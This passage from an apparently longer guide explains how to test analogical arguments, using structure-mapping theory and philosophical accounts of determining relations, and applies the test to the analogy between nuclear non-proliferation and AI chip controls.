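Both statements are reasonable, and they use the same relation. But if the relations correspond, their arguments must too, so the walker corresponds to the minority voters. In row 5, the walker corresponds to the Court. This gives the walker two counterparts, which violates one-to-one correspondence.

Under the engine's rules, rows 5 and 8 cannot belong to the same mapping. The mapping with row 5 would score higher because rows 6 and 7 depend on it, so row 8 would drop out and Ginsburg's conclusion would survive, though only in a weaker form. People who throw away their umbrellas are foolish partly because they get soaked themselves, whereas the judges who removed the approval rule did not put their own votes at risk. The analogy can therefore support the claim that the decision lets the harm back in, but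 not that the Court acted against its own interests.

A tester can restore one-to-one correspondence in the table by replacing both the Court and the voters with "the United States", which then both discards the rule and suffers from the discrimination. But this works only by hiding the fact that some people made the decision and others bore the consequences. When a pairing breaks, the tester should record the break before trying to fix it, because it may point to a real difference between the cases.

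### A sound mapping can carry a false conclusion

Psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence for structure-mapping theory, an account of how people understand analogies. In one study that Gentner describes, people wrote down their interpretations of comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges sorted the statements into attributes and relations. People wrote more about relations than attributes, and they found an analogy more apt when they had written more about relations.

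Another experiment suggests that people first align the two sides of a comparison without regard to direction, and that direction matters only once they start to draw inferences. Gentner and Forbus report that Wolff and Gentner showed people metaphors such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers", either as written or reversed. People who had to answer within half a second found both versions equally comprehensible, though they already rejected scrambled sentences. People given 1.6 seconds strongly preferred the original.

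Aligning the two cases does not show that the inferences are true. Gentner compares her rules to grammar, which lets a listener work out what "Man bites dog" means without believing it. Whether to accept an analogy depends on whether its inferences are plausible, which she treats as a separate question. Falkenhainer and colleagues likewise call a candidate inference a surmise, and say that the score does not measure validity.

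The comparison between heat and water has misled people in this way. Because water is a substance, scientists supposed that a substance, which they called caloric, also flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Forbus and colleagues use caloric to illustrate how their program can invent an object in the target when an object in the analogue has no counterpart. Caloric does not exist, but the same comparison correctly suggests that a difference in temperature makes heat flow. Scientists could distinguish the true inference from the false one only by experimenting on heat.

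Ginsburg's argument is open to a similar challenge. The Court's majority thought conditions had changed greatly since the 1960s and the formula relied on outdated facts, so they disputed how far row 1 of the table was still true of the target. A reader can accept every pairing and still side with the majority, because alignment assumes the statements in each column are true.

A more systematic match does not always make a conclusion more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica, so by the systematicity principle the analogy should favour life there now. But cold makes life harder, so life was more likely on the earlier, warmer Mars. Anyone testing an analogy needs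 to know whether each matched element promotes or hinders the outcome, which is why the philosopher André Juthe's test involves finding the elements that determine it.

*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) recommends checking three things after mapping one case onto the other: whether the inferences are structurally consistent, whether they fit what is already known about the target, and, if there is a goal, whether they are relevant to it. For advanced AI, the check against known facts catches fewer errors than usual because so much about the target is still forecast.

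### Who writes the descriptions?

The repaired umbrella table illustrates an old objection to the whole approach. If the person describing the two cases can change the result by choosing different words, the result may come from the description rather than the matching.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, made this case against several programs that started from descriptions written by their programmers. They argued that the hard part of thinking is turning a confusing situation into a useful description, and that the choice of description depends on what the situation is being compared with. They therefore denied that a theorist could study matching alone and leave the descriptions to a separate module. They predicted that rigid, hand-coded representations "will in the long run prove to be a dead end".

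Their preferred model was Copycat, a program that solves puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, how should *ijk* change? Most people answer *ijl*. Copycat builds its description of each string while comparing it with the others, so it can describe the same string differently in different puzzles.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that people can build descriptions and compare them in alternation, and that researchers can still study each process separately. They also gave three answers to the charge that the engine's inputs are small and prepared in advance:

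- The inputs usually contain irrelevant and misleading material, so the program has to select the winning mapping from many possible matches. The diameters and flat tops in the heat example play this part.
- Some inputs have been very large, certainly compared with Copycat's.
- Other programs, built for other purposes, have written some of the inputs. One system, PHINEAS, received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it found a similar case of flowing liquid, used the engine to match the two and proposed a new process resembling heat flow.

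The reply shows that the matching process itself can reject a superficial match, in this case between water and coffee, when the description includes distractions. But Forbus and colleagues, who designed the engine, state in the same reply that the result of a comparison depends crucially on how the cases are represented. In an example from Falkenhainer and colleagues, "the block is red" and "the block's colour is red" are logically equivalent, but the program treats them differently because the first is an attribute and the second uses a quantity that can be matched with another. In 2017, Forbus and colleagues listed hand-coded descriptions among the limitations of most work in the field, including some of their own.

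The objection therefore applies fully to tests of AI analogies, where one person usually writes both columns and often knows which result they want. A tester can reduce the problem by describing each case fully before pairing any elements, including elements that don't seem to fit, and using statements about the target that an opponent would accept. If replacing "the Court" with "the United States" changes the result, the tester should record both versions.

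### Can software write them instead?

Gentner and Forbus report that over the past two decades the engine has mostly worked on descriptions that other systems produced, including programs that process language or images. One project combined a large language model with an older, rule-based language system to help a program learn by reading. Another used the engine in a kiosk that answers questions about a university's computer science department. These tasks are much narrower than describing the history of nuclear arms control, where historians disagree about what caused what.

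Researchers also disagree about whether language models can do the matching themselves. Gentner's 2025 article describes a study in which GPT-3 did well on a set of analogy problems, and a later one in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 did much worse than people on similar problems that were not in their training data. Those models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative AI can reason by analogy without a symbolic system attached.

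A tester can still ask a language model for a first list of elements, and may get some that a person with a favourite conclusion would have left out. But the list also reflects choices about what to include and which verbs to use, and it may repeat a comparison that is common in the model's training data, so it needs the same checking as one written by hand. The tester can also ask about each case in a separate session, without mentioning the other, so that the model cannot word the two descriptions to match.

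## Identify the elements that determine the outcome

Most matched elements in an aligned table don't affect the outcome. Anna's and Ben's gardens may match in soil, fencing and variety of tomato, but Anna's seedlings died because they were tender and frost settled on them. The tester has to find the elements of the analogue that produced the outcome and check whether the target has counterparts for them.

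### Why counting similarities is not enough

Counting similarities cannot replace identifying the elements that determine the outcome. John Stuart Mill's rule for analogies relies on such a count. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the probability that they also share some further property is 0.9. But the count depends on how somebody writes the list. "Has an engine, four wheels and a steering wheel" counts as three similarities and "is a car" as one. The list is also never a random sample, because advocates of an analogy look for similarities and critics look for differences.

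A complete and unbiased list would not solve the problem either. *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (Davies and Russell, 1987) gives the example of a person who examines a single red robin and finds that its legs are longer than its beak and that its beak has a scratch. It is reasonable to infer that the next red robin's legs will also be longer than its beak, but not that its beak will be scratched. Both inferences compare the same two birds, so the amount of similarity between the birds cannot explain why only one inference is good.

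Counting shared properties can also select the wrong analogue. Davies and Russell give a program the task of working out the native language of Jack, a British man who is six feet tall. Its data include Giuseppe, an Italian man of the same height, and Jill, a British woman who is two inches shorter. Giuseppe shares more of the listed properties with Jack, but the program picks Jill and answers "English" because its data also include the rule that nationality determines native language.

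### Juthe's two relations

Juthe (2015), in *Analogical Argument Schemes and Complex Argumentation*, replaces overall similarity with two relations. The vertical relation runs down one column of the table, from the determining elements of a case to its assigned predicate. The horizontal relation runs across the columns and pairs each determining element of the analogue with exactly one element of the target. The argument then has this form:

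1. Certain elements of the analogue determine its assigned predicate.
2. Each of these elements corresponds one-to-one with an element of the target.
3. So the target has the assigned predicate too, or an equivalent of it.

On this account, an element without a vertical relation to the predicate is irrelevant, no matter how well it matches. "Determine" here includes both causing, as frost causes a seedling's death, and justifying, as a promise justifies a duty.

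Juthe stresses that the vertical relation is a claim about one particular case. Anna has to show that frost killed her seedlings last April, not that frost always or even usually kills seedlings. Someone who argues from a historical case likewise needs evidence of what produced the outcome in that case.

Corresponding elements can differ in kind. *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis* (Juthe, 2020) gives the example of a Porsche that is fast because of its aerodynamic shape and a Chevrolet that is fast because of its strong engine. Juthe pairs the shape with the engine because each makes its car fast. Such pairings allow comparisons between very different cases, but they are risky. A tester can pair the engine with the shape only if they already know that a strong engine makes the Chevrolet fast, and then they don't need the Porsche to conclude that the Chevrolet is fast. When counterparts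 differ in kind, the tester should therefore record the separate evidence that the target's element can have the same effect, because the argument depends mostly on that evidence.

Juthe also distinguishes between definite determining relations, which guarantee the predicate and make an analogy conclusive, and non-definite ones, which only make the predicate more likely. Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, give a conclusive example by showing that an argument about a cat on a mat and another about the stock market have the same logical form. If the first is valid because of its form, the second must be valid too. For an inconclusive analogy, Juthe imagines someone who knows that a Porsche in the $40,000 price range is excellent and infers that a Chevrolet at the same price probably is too, since price often goes with quality but doesn't guarantee it.

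Analogies from history are nearly always inconclusive, because historical causes rarely guarantee their effects. Even when the link between certain elements and a past outcome is definite, the argument can fail if it pairs those elements with the wrong features of advanced AI, or if something else about AI counteracts them.

### The test

The following procedure expands steps 4 to 6 of the full test. Each step ends in a pass, a fail or an undecided.

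1. Check that the assigned predicate is true of the analogue. It's a pass if reliable sources agree that it is, a fail if it is false, and undecided if they disagree.
2. Pick out the determining elements and write down how each helped to bring about or justify the predicate. It's a pass if there is good evidence for every link, a fail if the evidence points to a cause or reason that is not on the list, and undecided if the evidence is thin or conflicting.
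3. Find the counterpart of each determining element in the target. It's a pass if each has exactly one, standing in the same relations. It's a fail if an element that the outcome required has none. It's undecided if people dispute the counterpart, or if it is a forecast with little support.
4. Search the target for anything that removes or blocks a determining element or counteracts its effect. It's a pass if a serious search finds nothing, a fail if it finds something that would clearly prevent the outcome, and undecided if it finds something whose effect is unclear.
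5. Compare the wording of the conclusion with the strength of the determining relation. It's a pass if the conclusion claims no more than the relation supports, a fail if it claims more, and undecided if nobody can tell how strong the relation is.

If any step fails, the argument fails as it stands, although the tester may reword it and start again. If no step fails but at least one is undecided, the result is undecided. A fail doesn't show that the conclusion is false, since slugs may still eat Ben's seedlings.

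### A trial run with pilots and rulers

In *Analogical Arguments*, Macagno, Walton and Tindale discuss an argument from the Roman philosopher Boethius that cities should not choose their rulers by lot, because nobody appoints a ship's pilot that way. Macagno and colleagues think the comparison depends on a category that covers both jobs: work that requires a special skill and makes a person responsible for others.

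The analogue is choosing a pilot, the target is choosing a ruler, and the assigned predicate is "nobody should do this by lot". Three elements seem to justify the predicate for pilots: steering takes an uncommon skill, the lives of the people on board depend on that skill, and a lottery doesn't select for it.

| Step | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicate | Almost everyone agrees that a crew should not draw lots for its pilot. | Pass |
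| 2. Determining elements | If anyone could steer, or if the ship were a toy on a pond, a lottery would do no harm. | Pass |
| 3. Counterparts | Citizens depend on their ruler, and a lottery ignores skill here too. But people dispute whether ruling takes an uncommon skill. | Undecided |
| 4. Counteracting elements | Rich families can buy elections and keep power for themselves. A lottery makes this harder, and ships have no similar problem. | Undecided |
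| 5. Strength | "Not at all" rules lotteries out completely. The determining elements only supply a reason against them, which other reasons may outweigh. | Fail |

The argument fails as worded, but the tester can weaken the conclusion to "there is a reason against choosing rulers by lot". Steps 4 and 5 then pass, because a reason can exist even if others outweigh it. Step 3 is still undecided. Classical Athens filled most public offices by lot but elected its generals, presumably because the Athenians thought that command took a skill that routine administration did not. If the tester replaces "rulers" with "generals", step 3 also passes. The analogy then supports only the weaker and narrower conclusion that there is a reason against choosing generals by lot.

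### Hesse's causal relations

Juthe allows many kinds of determining relation, but Mary Hesse, who devised the two-column table, accepted only causal ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she also required that the two cases share observable properties and that the target not be known to lack any essential property or causal relation of the analogue.

The causal condition excludes analogies in mathematics and moral arguments like the one about pilots. It also excludes some good scientific analogies. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to kill animals. Metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He knew that the attraction and the twelve features went together in laboratory electricity, but he knew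 of no causal link between them.

But Franklin used the analogy only to justify an experiment, which could quickly show whether he was wrong. For a forecast that nobody can check for years, Hesse's condition is safer. A correlation without a known cause may disappear when circumstances change, and the forecaster could not tell which circumstances matter.

Hesse's ban on essential differences is too strict, because a difference is essential only in relation to a particular conclusion. She considered the analogy between heat and a flowing liquid unacceptable once scientists had discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of liquids. But the inference that a difference in temperature makes heat flow doesn't depend on conservation.

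### Davies and Russell's determination rules

Davies and Russell looked for background knowledge that would make an analogy logically valid without making the analogue superfluous. The rule "everything with property P has property Q" does not meet this requirement, because anyone who knows it can apply it directly to the target. They propose a weaker rule:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

In words, either everything with P has Q, or nothing with P has Q. *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance* (Davies, 1988) gives the example of cars leaving San Francisco over the Golden Gate Bridge. A visitor may assume that either all of them pay a toll or none do, without knowing which. If the visitor then sees one driver pay, they can conclude that all the others pay too.

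For properties with more than two possible values, the rule becomes:

∀x,y F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

The rule is that if two things match on F, they also match on G. For example, let F be a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and let G be its value. John's car is a 1982 Ford Mustang GLX with a V6 engine, in good condition, and is worth $3,500. Bob's car matches it on all six points, so it is also worth $3,500. The rule and a description of Bob's car are not enough to work out this price, so we also need to know what John's car is worth. If Bob's car were in poor condition, the two cars would not match on F, and we could not infer anything about its value, not even that it was lower.

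A set of factors can determine an outcome even if some of them are irrelevant. Davies points out that a person's postcode and the niceness of their neighbours together determine which American state they live in, but the postcode does so alone. He counts a factor as relevant only if it is a necessary part of some set that determines the outcome. A tester can apply this to step 2 by removing each element in turn and checking whether the rest would still determine the outcome.

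A true rule is hard to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that medical researchers test drugs on animals because they don't know all the factors that affect a drug's action. Similarly, nobody has an established list of the factors that determine whether governments can control a new technology. Someone who assumes such a list makes the argument valid, but adds a premise at least as hard to defend as the original analogy.

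### Bartha's requirements

The philosopher Paul Bartha requires two less demanding things. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the analogue between the features that the cases share and the further feature that the argument transfers to the target. The second, potential for generalisation, is some reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, which includes there being no known critical disanalogy.

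The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his approach with geometry. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. With a perimeter of 20, for example, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, while a 4 by 6 rectangle has an area of 24. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area.

Here the prior association is a proof, so the critical features are whatever the proof uses. One proof starts from the fact that positive numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The two sides of a rectangle with a fixed perimeter have a fixed sum, and their product is the area. The same reasoning applies to a box with a fixed surface area if the sides of the rectangle correspond to the faces of the box. The areas of three faces that meet at a corner add up to half the surface area, and their product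 is the square of the volume, so the volume is largest when the faces are equal and the box is a cube. A critic might object that the three edges of the box do not have a fixed sum, but that is a critical disanalogy only if the sides of the rectangle correspond to edges. With a surface area of 54, a cube has a volume of 27, while a box measuring 1 by 3 by 6 has a volume of 18.

Few historical arguments come with a proof to inspect, which makes it harder to say which features are critical. *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* criticises Bartha's account for relying on ambiguous concepts of this kind. Bartha's ban on known critical disanalogies also favours people who know little, because they know of few differences. Step 4 of the test therefore requires a search for differences before anyone can record a pass.

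Bartha's requirements are meant to show only that a conclusion deserves investigation, not how probable it is.

### Does the analogue matter once the rule is known?

If Anna knows that frost kills every unprotected tomato seedling and that frost is coming to Ben's garden, she can predict his loss without mentioning her own. Philosophers on both sides of a long dispute accept that some analogies can be dropped in this way. They disagree about whether others contribute something that no deductive argument (one whose premises guarantee its conclusion) could replace. Juthe holds that analogy is its own kind of inference. David Botting rejects this, and *The Cumulative Force of Analogies* (Botting, 2018) defends reconstructing analogies as deductive arguments against most of Juthe's objections.

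Juthe argues that the general rule is often unavailable, and the pilot example supports this. The rule there might be "Nobody should choose people by lot for work on which others' lives depend." Courts that can impose long prison sentences choose jurors by lot, so many people would reject the rule while still agreeing about pilots. A defender could add "unless something counteracts this", but Juthe replies that such a clause only restates the inference as a premise, and he is right that it adds no evidence.

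An arguer who states no rule still takes on a general commitment. Davies observes that if similarities are sufficient for one target, they must also be sufficient for any other target that has them. A critic can therefore ask whether a third case resembles the analogue but lacks the predicate, which is one of the standard questions Macagno and colleagues list for analogies.

Botting also argues that a deductive argument can need its analogue, and cites a scheme by the philosopher Bruce Waller. In this scheme, two people agree about one case, most plausibly because they accept a principle that also covers a second case. To be consistent, they must accept the second case too. In an example adapted from Woods and Hudak, a father gives pocket money to his son Bobby because Bobby is his young child. Billy is also his young child, so the father should give Billy some or explain the difference.

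Juthe replies that the principle alone supports the conclusion. An argument that bananas are healthy also has to refer to bananas, he says, but nobody would call "argument by bananas" a special kind of inference. Botting (2021), in *Deductive analogy defended*, answers that Juthe has misread the scheme by leaving out the agreement between the two people. The scheme's conclusion is about what consistency requires, not about whether the second claim is true.

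Botting's reading of the scheme is the better one, but it makes the scheme less useful for forecasts. The father can restore consistency by stopping Bobby's pocket money. But someone predicting what will happen with a new technology needs a true conclusion, and two consistent beliefs can both be false.

Botting also accuses Juthe of circular reasoning, because Juthe treats the role analogy plays in his own reconstruction as a sign that the reconstruction is correct. The charge is fair, but it rules out only one of the several signs Juthe relies on.

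Botting concedes that adding analogues makes an argument stronger, whereas a deductively valid argument can't become more valid. This is the strongest support for Juthe's view. Botting concludes that analogies are a form of inductive evidence, while Juthe still considers them a separate kind. A tester doesn't need to decide between them, because a second good analogue adds support on either view.

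Whether a tester needs the past case depends on which kind of rule they know. A tester who knows a rule that states the outcome, such as "every car of this type is worth $3,500," doesn't need John's car and should drop the analogue and argue from the rule. If the tester knows only which factors matter, as in "cars of the same type have the same value," they need the past case to find out what those factors lead to. In history, people usually know neither kind of rule for certain, and the past case then serves as evidence about both.

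### How to find determining elements in history

Historians cannot rerun the past with one element missing, so testers have to combine several indirect methods. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good case to practise on. Governments agreed in this treaty to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. They later tightened the treaty into a phase-out, which largely succeeded. Suppose someone proposes that two elements determined this outcome: the prospect of substitutes for CFCs, and proof that CFCs had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

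**Counterfactuals.** The tester imagines the case with one element removed and everything else unchanged, then asks whether the outcome would still have occurred. For example, would governments have agreed to cut CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol if no substitutes had been in prospect? The answer should rest on evidence about what the people involved wanted and could do. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had long opposed regulation but supported international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to develop alternatives. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prospect of substitutes made a difference.

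Counterfactuals can mislead when an outcome has a backup cause. If frost struck Anna's garden on Monday and again on Tuesday, Monday's frost killed her seedlings, but Tuesday's would have killed them anyway. The tester should therefore also ask what would have happened without either cause. Removing one element may also change others. For example, DuPont might have lobbied against the treaty if there had been no prospect of substitutes.

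**Comparison of near cases.** A near case shares most of the analogue's elements but differs in the suspected cause or in the outcome. For the phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, one near case is the pesticide methyl bromide, which governments later added to the same treaty with a phase-out date of 2005 for rich countries. The United States kept obtaining exemptions for years afterwards, partly because strawberry growers said they had no adequate alternative. The treaty and most of the governments were the same, which strengthens the case that the availability of substitutes mattered to the CFC phase-out. The comparison is imperfect because farmers and chemical companies also differ in political influence.

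To trace causes, the tester writes down each step by which the element supposedly led to the outcome and looks for dated records of every step. This method counts against the claim that proof of what caused the ozone hole led governments to sign the Montreal Protocol. British scientists reported the hole in 1985, so it may have alarmed governments before they signed. But the measurements that firmly linked it to chlorine from CFCs became public at the end of September 1987, about two weeks after the signing. The proof can't have caused the original agreement, although it may have helped bring about the later phase-out. The tester should therefore specify whether the assigned predicate refers to the agreement or the phase-out.

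An element should pass step 2 when at least two of these methods support it and none counts against it. If the methods disagree, the result is undecided. Tracing deserves particular weight when it shows that a supposed cause came too late to have produced the outcome, because a plausible account of motives doesn't change when events happened.

### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case can show that something is possible. The Montreal Protocol, for example, shows that governments can agree to give up a profitable product. A single case can also show that an element isn't necessary, if the outcome occurred without it, or isn't sufficient, if the element was present but the outcome didn't occur.

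A single historical case cannot show how often the same elements lead to the same outcome. Researchers also can't use it to separate causes that were present together throughout, unless the records show how each one worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that scientists can sometimes generalise from one careful experiment, but only if they control the materials well and their background assumptions are secure. Historical cases rarely meet either condition.

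How much we can learn from one case depends on how uniform similar cases are. Davies describes a traveller on a desert island who sees one green bird of an unknown species and wonders whether the next will be green too. The traveller knows ten other species. Davies would estimate the chance by finding, for each known species, the probability that two of its birds have the same colour, and then averaging over the species. If the probability is 1 for nine species and 0.2 for the tenth, and all ten count equally, the estimate is (9 × 1 + 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.92, so one bird is a good guide to the next. If the probability were 0.5 for all ten, the estimate would be 0.5, and one bird would be a poor guide.

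Someone who argues from the Montreal Protocol to a new treaty likewise needs to know how much results vary among treaties that are similar in the elements that determine the outcome. They can learn this only from other treaties.

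## Worked test: from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

People draw two conclusions about AI from nuclear history. The first is that governments may be able to limit who builds advanced AI by tracking computer chips, as they tracked uranium and plutonium. The second is that rival powers may be able to deter each other from using AI to dominate the world, as the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other from attacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for both.

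The first conclusion passes the test if it is worded narrowly, and the second fails. Both arguments start from the same history, but different elements of it produced the two outcomes, and AI has good counterparts only for the elements that produced the first.

### Fissile material as a bottleneck

The analogue is the control of fissile material since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Treaty members without nuclear weapons declare their material, the IAEA inspects it, and exporting countries restrict sales of the material and of the equipment for making it. The conclusion to test is that controlling the supply of advanced chips lets governments limit who trains the most capable AI models.

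The assigned predicate is true of nuclear weapons as long as "limit" doesn't mean "prevent". Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) cites a count of seven states that pursued them while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Of these, only North Korea acquired them, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty first.

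The next step is to check whether scarce material helped bring this about. The Manhattan Project's accounts suggest that it did. More than 80% of the money went to the industrial plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. The design was within reach of a small team. In the 1960s, the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design.

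Scarce material was not the only reason so few states built a bomb. Many never wanted one, and some relied on an ally's. The nuclear scholar R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that many countries can now build centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without foreign help, so export controls matter less than people think. His argument casts more doubt on whether controlling the material will limit the spread of bombs in the future than on whether it did in the past. The claim that control of the material helped to limit who built a bomb therefore still passes the test.

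### Are chips the uranium or the centrifuges?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, and compares chips to uranium because both are inputs that are hard to produce.

The second comparison breaks one-to-one correspondence because it makes chips correspond to both the uranium and the centrifuges that enrich it. Enrichment spins uranium gas in centrifuges to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. If training corresponds to enrichment, then chips correspond to the centrifuges. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, so the weights would correspond to the enriched uranium.

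The choice matters in practice because chips that finish training one model can start on the next, whereas the material in a bomb stays there. A regulator who counts chips therefore learns how much training somebody could do each year, and has to track every chip for as long as it works. Control takes more work but is still possible, since exporters restrict centrifuges as well as uranium. The table below pairs chips with fissile material, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, and the tester should record the other pairing beside it.

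Chips are essential under either pairing. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear comparison but accept that an advanced model requires specialised chips, just as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

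Chips are also hard to make. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Baker considers this supply chain much more concentrated than uranium's, so AI has more of the determining element than nuclear weapons do. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. They also note that Nvidia has repeatedly found ways around American export rules, which suggests that sellers may not want to enforce them.

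### How much is enough?

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, fuel for most power reactors 3 to 5%, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. The physics of the chain reaction sets the scale of these figures, and they have hardly changed in decades.

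A similar figure for AI can be worked out roughly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed for 90 days, one chip gets through

4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations,

so the whole job would take about 6,400 chips. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023, and 6,400 is less than 0.2% of that.

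Unlike the 25 kg figure for uranium, the number of chips needed to match GPT-4 falls over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, the same performance would take 800 chips after two years and 100 after four. A licensing rule that applied only to owners of more than 6,000 chips would soon miss developers who could match GPT-4 with fewer.

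But the conclusion under test is about the most capable models, and the computing power needed to train those has gone up. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in developers' largest training runs grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how governments might regulate AI through chips, Sastry and colleagues (2024) calculate that if past trends held, training a leading model in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of American GDP. They doubt that growth can continue at this rate unless the returns are immense.

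Controls on chips can therefore keep a latecomer from reaching the frontier, but they can't keep a given capability scarce forever. Sastry and colleagues suggest that such policies may influence "not whether but when" certain capabilities become available, and that society should use the time to prepare.

### What happens when somebody copies the weights

Sastry and colleagues name two ways the comparison between chips and uranium fails. The smaller one is that chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with a radiation detector, and inspectors can't use the chemical and radioactive traces that much nuclear inspection relies on.

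The larger difference is that a stolen model is easier to use than a stolen bomb design. A state that steals a bomb design still needs the fissile material, as the Livermore exercise suggests, but someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't need the thousands of chips that trained it, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Sastry and colleagues think a person with moderate expertise in machine learning could get round the controls on chips in this way. They find no obvious parallel in the spread of nuclear weapons.

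Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point. They say that once a developer publishes the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction, those weights are "irreversibly proliferated", and they propose an international ban on publishing models above certain skill levels, such as that of an expert virologist. They think it is feasible to keep weights from terrorists but implausible to keep them from a superpower's spies. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards by training it a little further.

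Much of this copying is legal. In 2024, Klyman and Piliero wrote that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the leaders by about three months on average. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points on its index (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*). The Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Index points don't convert into months, but the gap suggests that open models are useful for most of what the best models do.

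Copying is a critical disanalogy if the conclusion is about limiting who can use advanced AI, because anyone with a model's file can use the model without the chips needed to train it. But the file doesn't give them the chips to train a better model, so copying isn't critical if the conclusion is about limiting who can train advanced AI.

### The result for chips

| Determining element | Proposed counterpart | Evidence | Verdict |
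|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build a bomb without fissile material. | Nobody can train a leading model without a great many advanced chips. | Test scores rise closely with training compute, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. | Pass |
| Only large, specialised plants make the material. | Only a few companies make the chips and the machines that print them. | Baker finds the chip supply more concentrated than the uranium supply. | Pass |
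| The quantity needed hardly falls. | The number of chips needed doesn't fall. | It falls quickly for a fixed level of performance, but the largest training runs have kept growing. | Pass for the most capable models, fail for a fixed level |
| Governments can notice a diversion large enough to matter. | Governments can notice a cluster of chips large enough to matter. | Chips give off no radiation, but the largest data centres use as much power as a city. | Pass for the largest clusters, undecided for small ones |
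| A design can't replace the material. | A copied model can't replace the chips. | Copied weights spare the user the training, but not the training of a better model. | Pass for training, fail for use |

The fourth row depends on the size of the data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* shows a 960-megawatt data-centre campus beside the nuclear plant that powers it, and describes both as easy to detect. But 6,400 H100 chips and their cooling would use about 10 megawatts, which would not stand out on an ordinary industrial estate.

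Several things counteract the controls. Smugglers move chips, companies rent them in other countries, and Sastry and colleagues warn that American export rules encourage others to build a supply chain without American parts. Nuclear controls were evaded in similar ways, and North Korea built up its programme partly through illegal trading networks. These problems weaken the controls, but they are compatible with a conclusion that says only "can limit".

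The argument therefore passes the test if it claims only that governments that control the supply of advanced chips can limit who trains the most capable models, as long as training them takes very large numbers of those chips. That condition is a forecast. The argument fails if it claims that governments can keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by controlling chips, because trained models can be copied.

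Klyman and Piliero raise another objection, which also counts only against the wider claim. A country can run reactors without enriching uranium to weapons grade, so inspectors have a threshold to monitor, whereas the same AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Stopping harmful uses requires such a threshold, but a government that only wants to decide who gets 100,000 chips doesn't need one.

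### Can inspectors check how a country uses its chips?

A seller can withhold chips without inspecting anything. A treaty on how states may use chips they already own is harder, because each side needs to know that the other is complying. Baker studied this problem mainly while working as a contractor for OpenAI.

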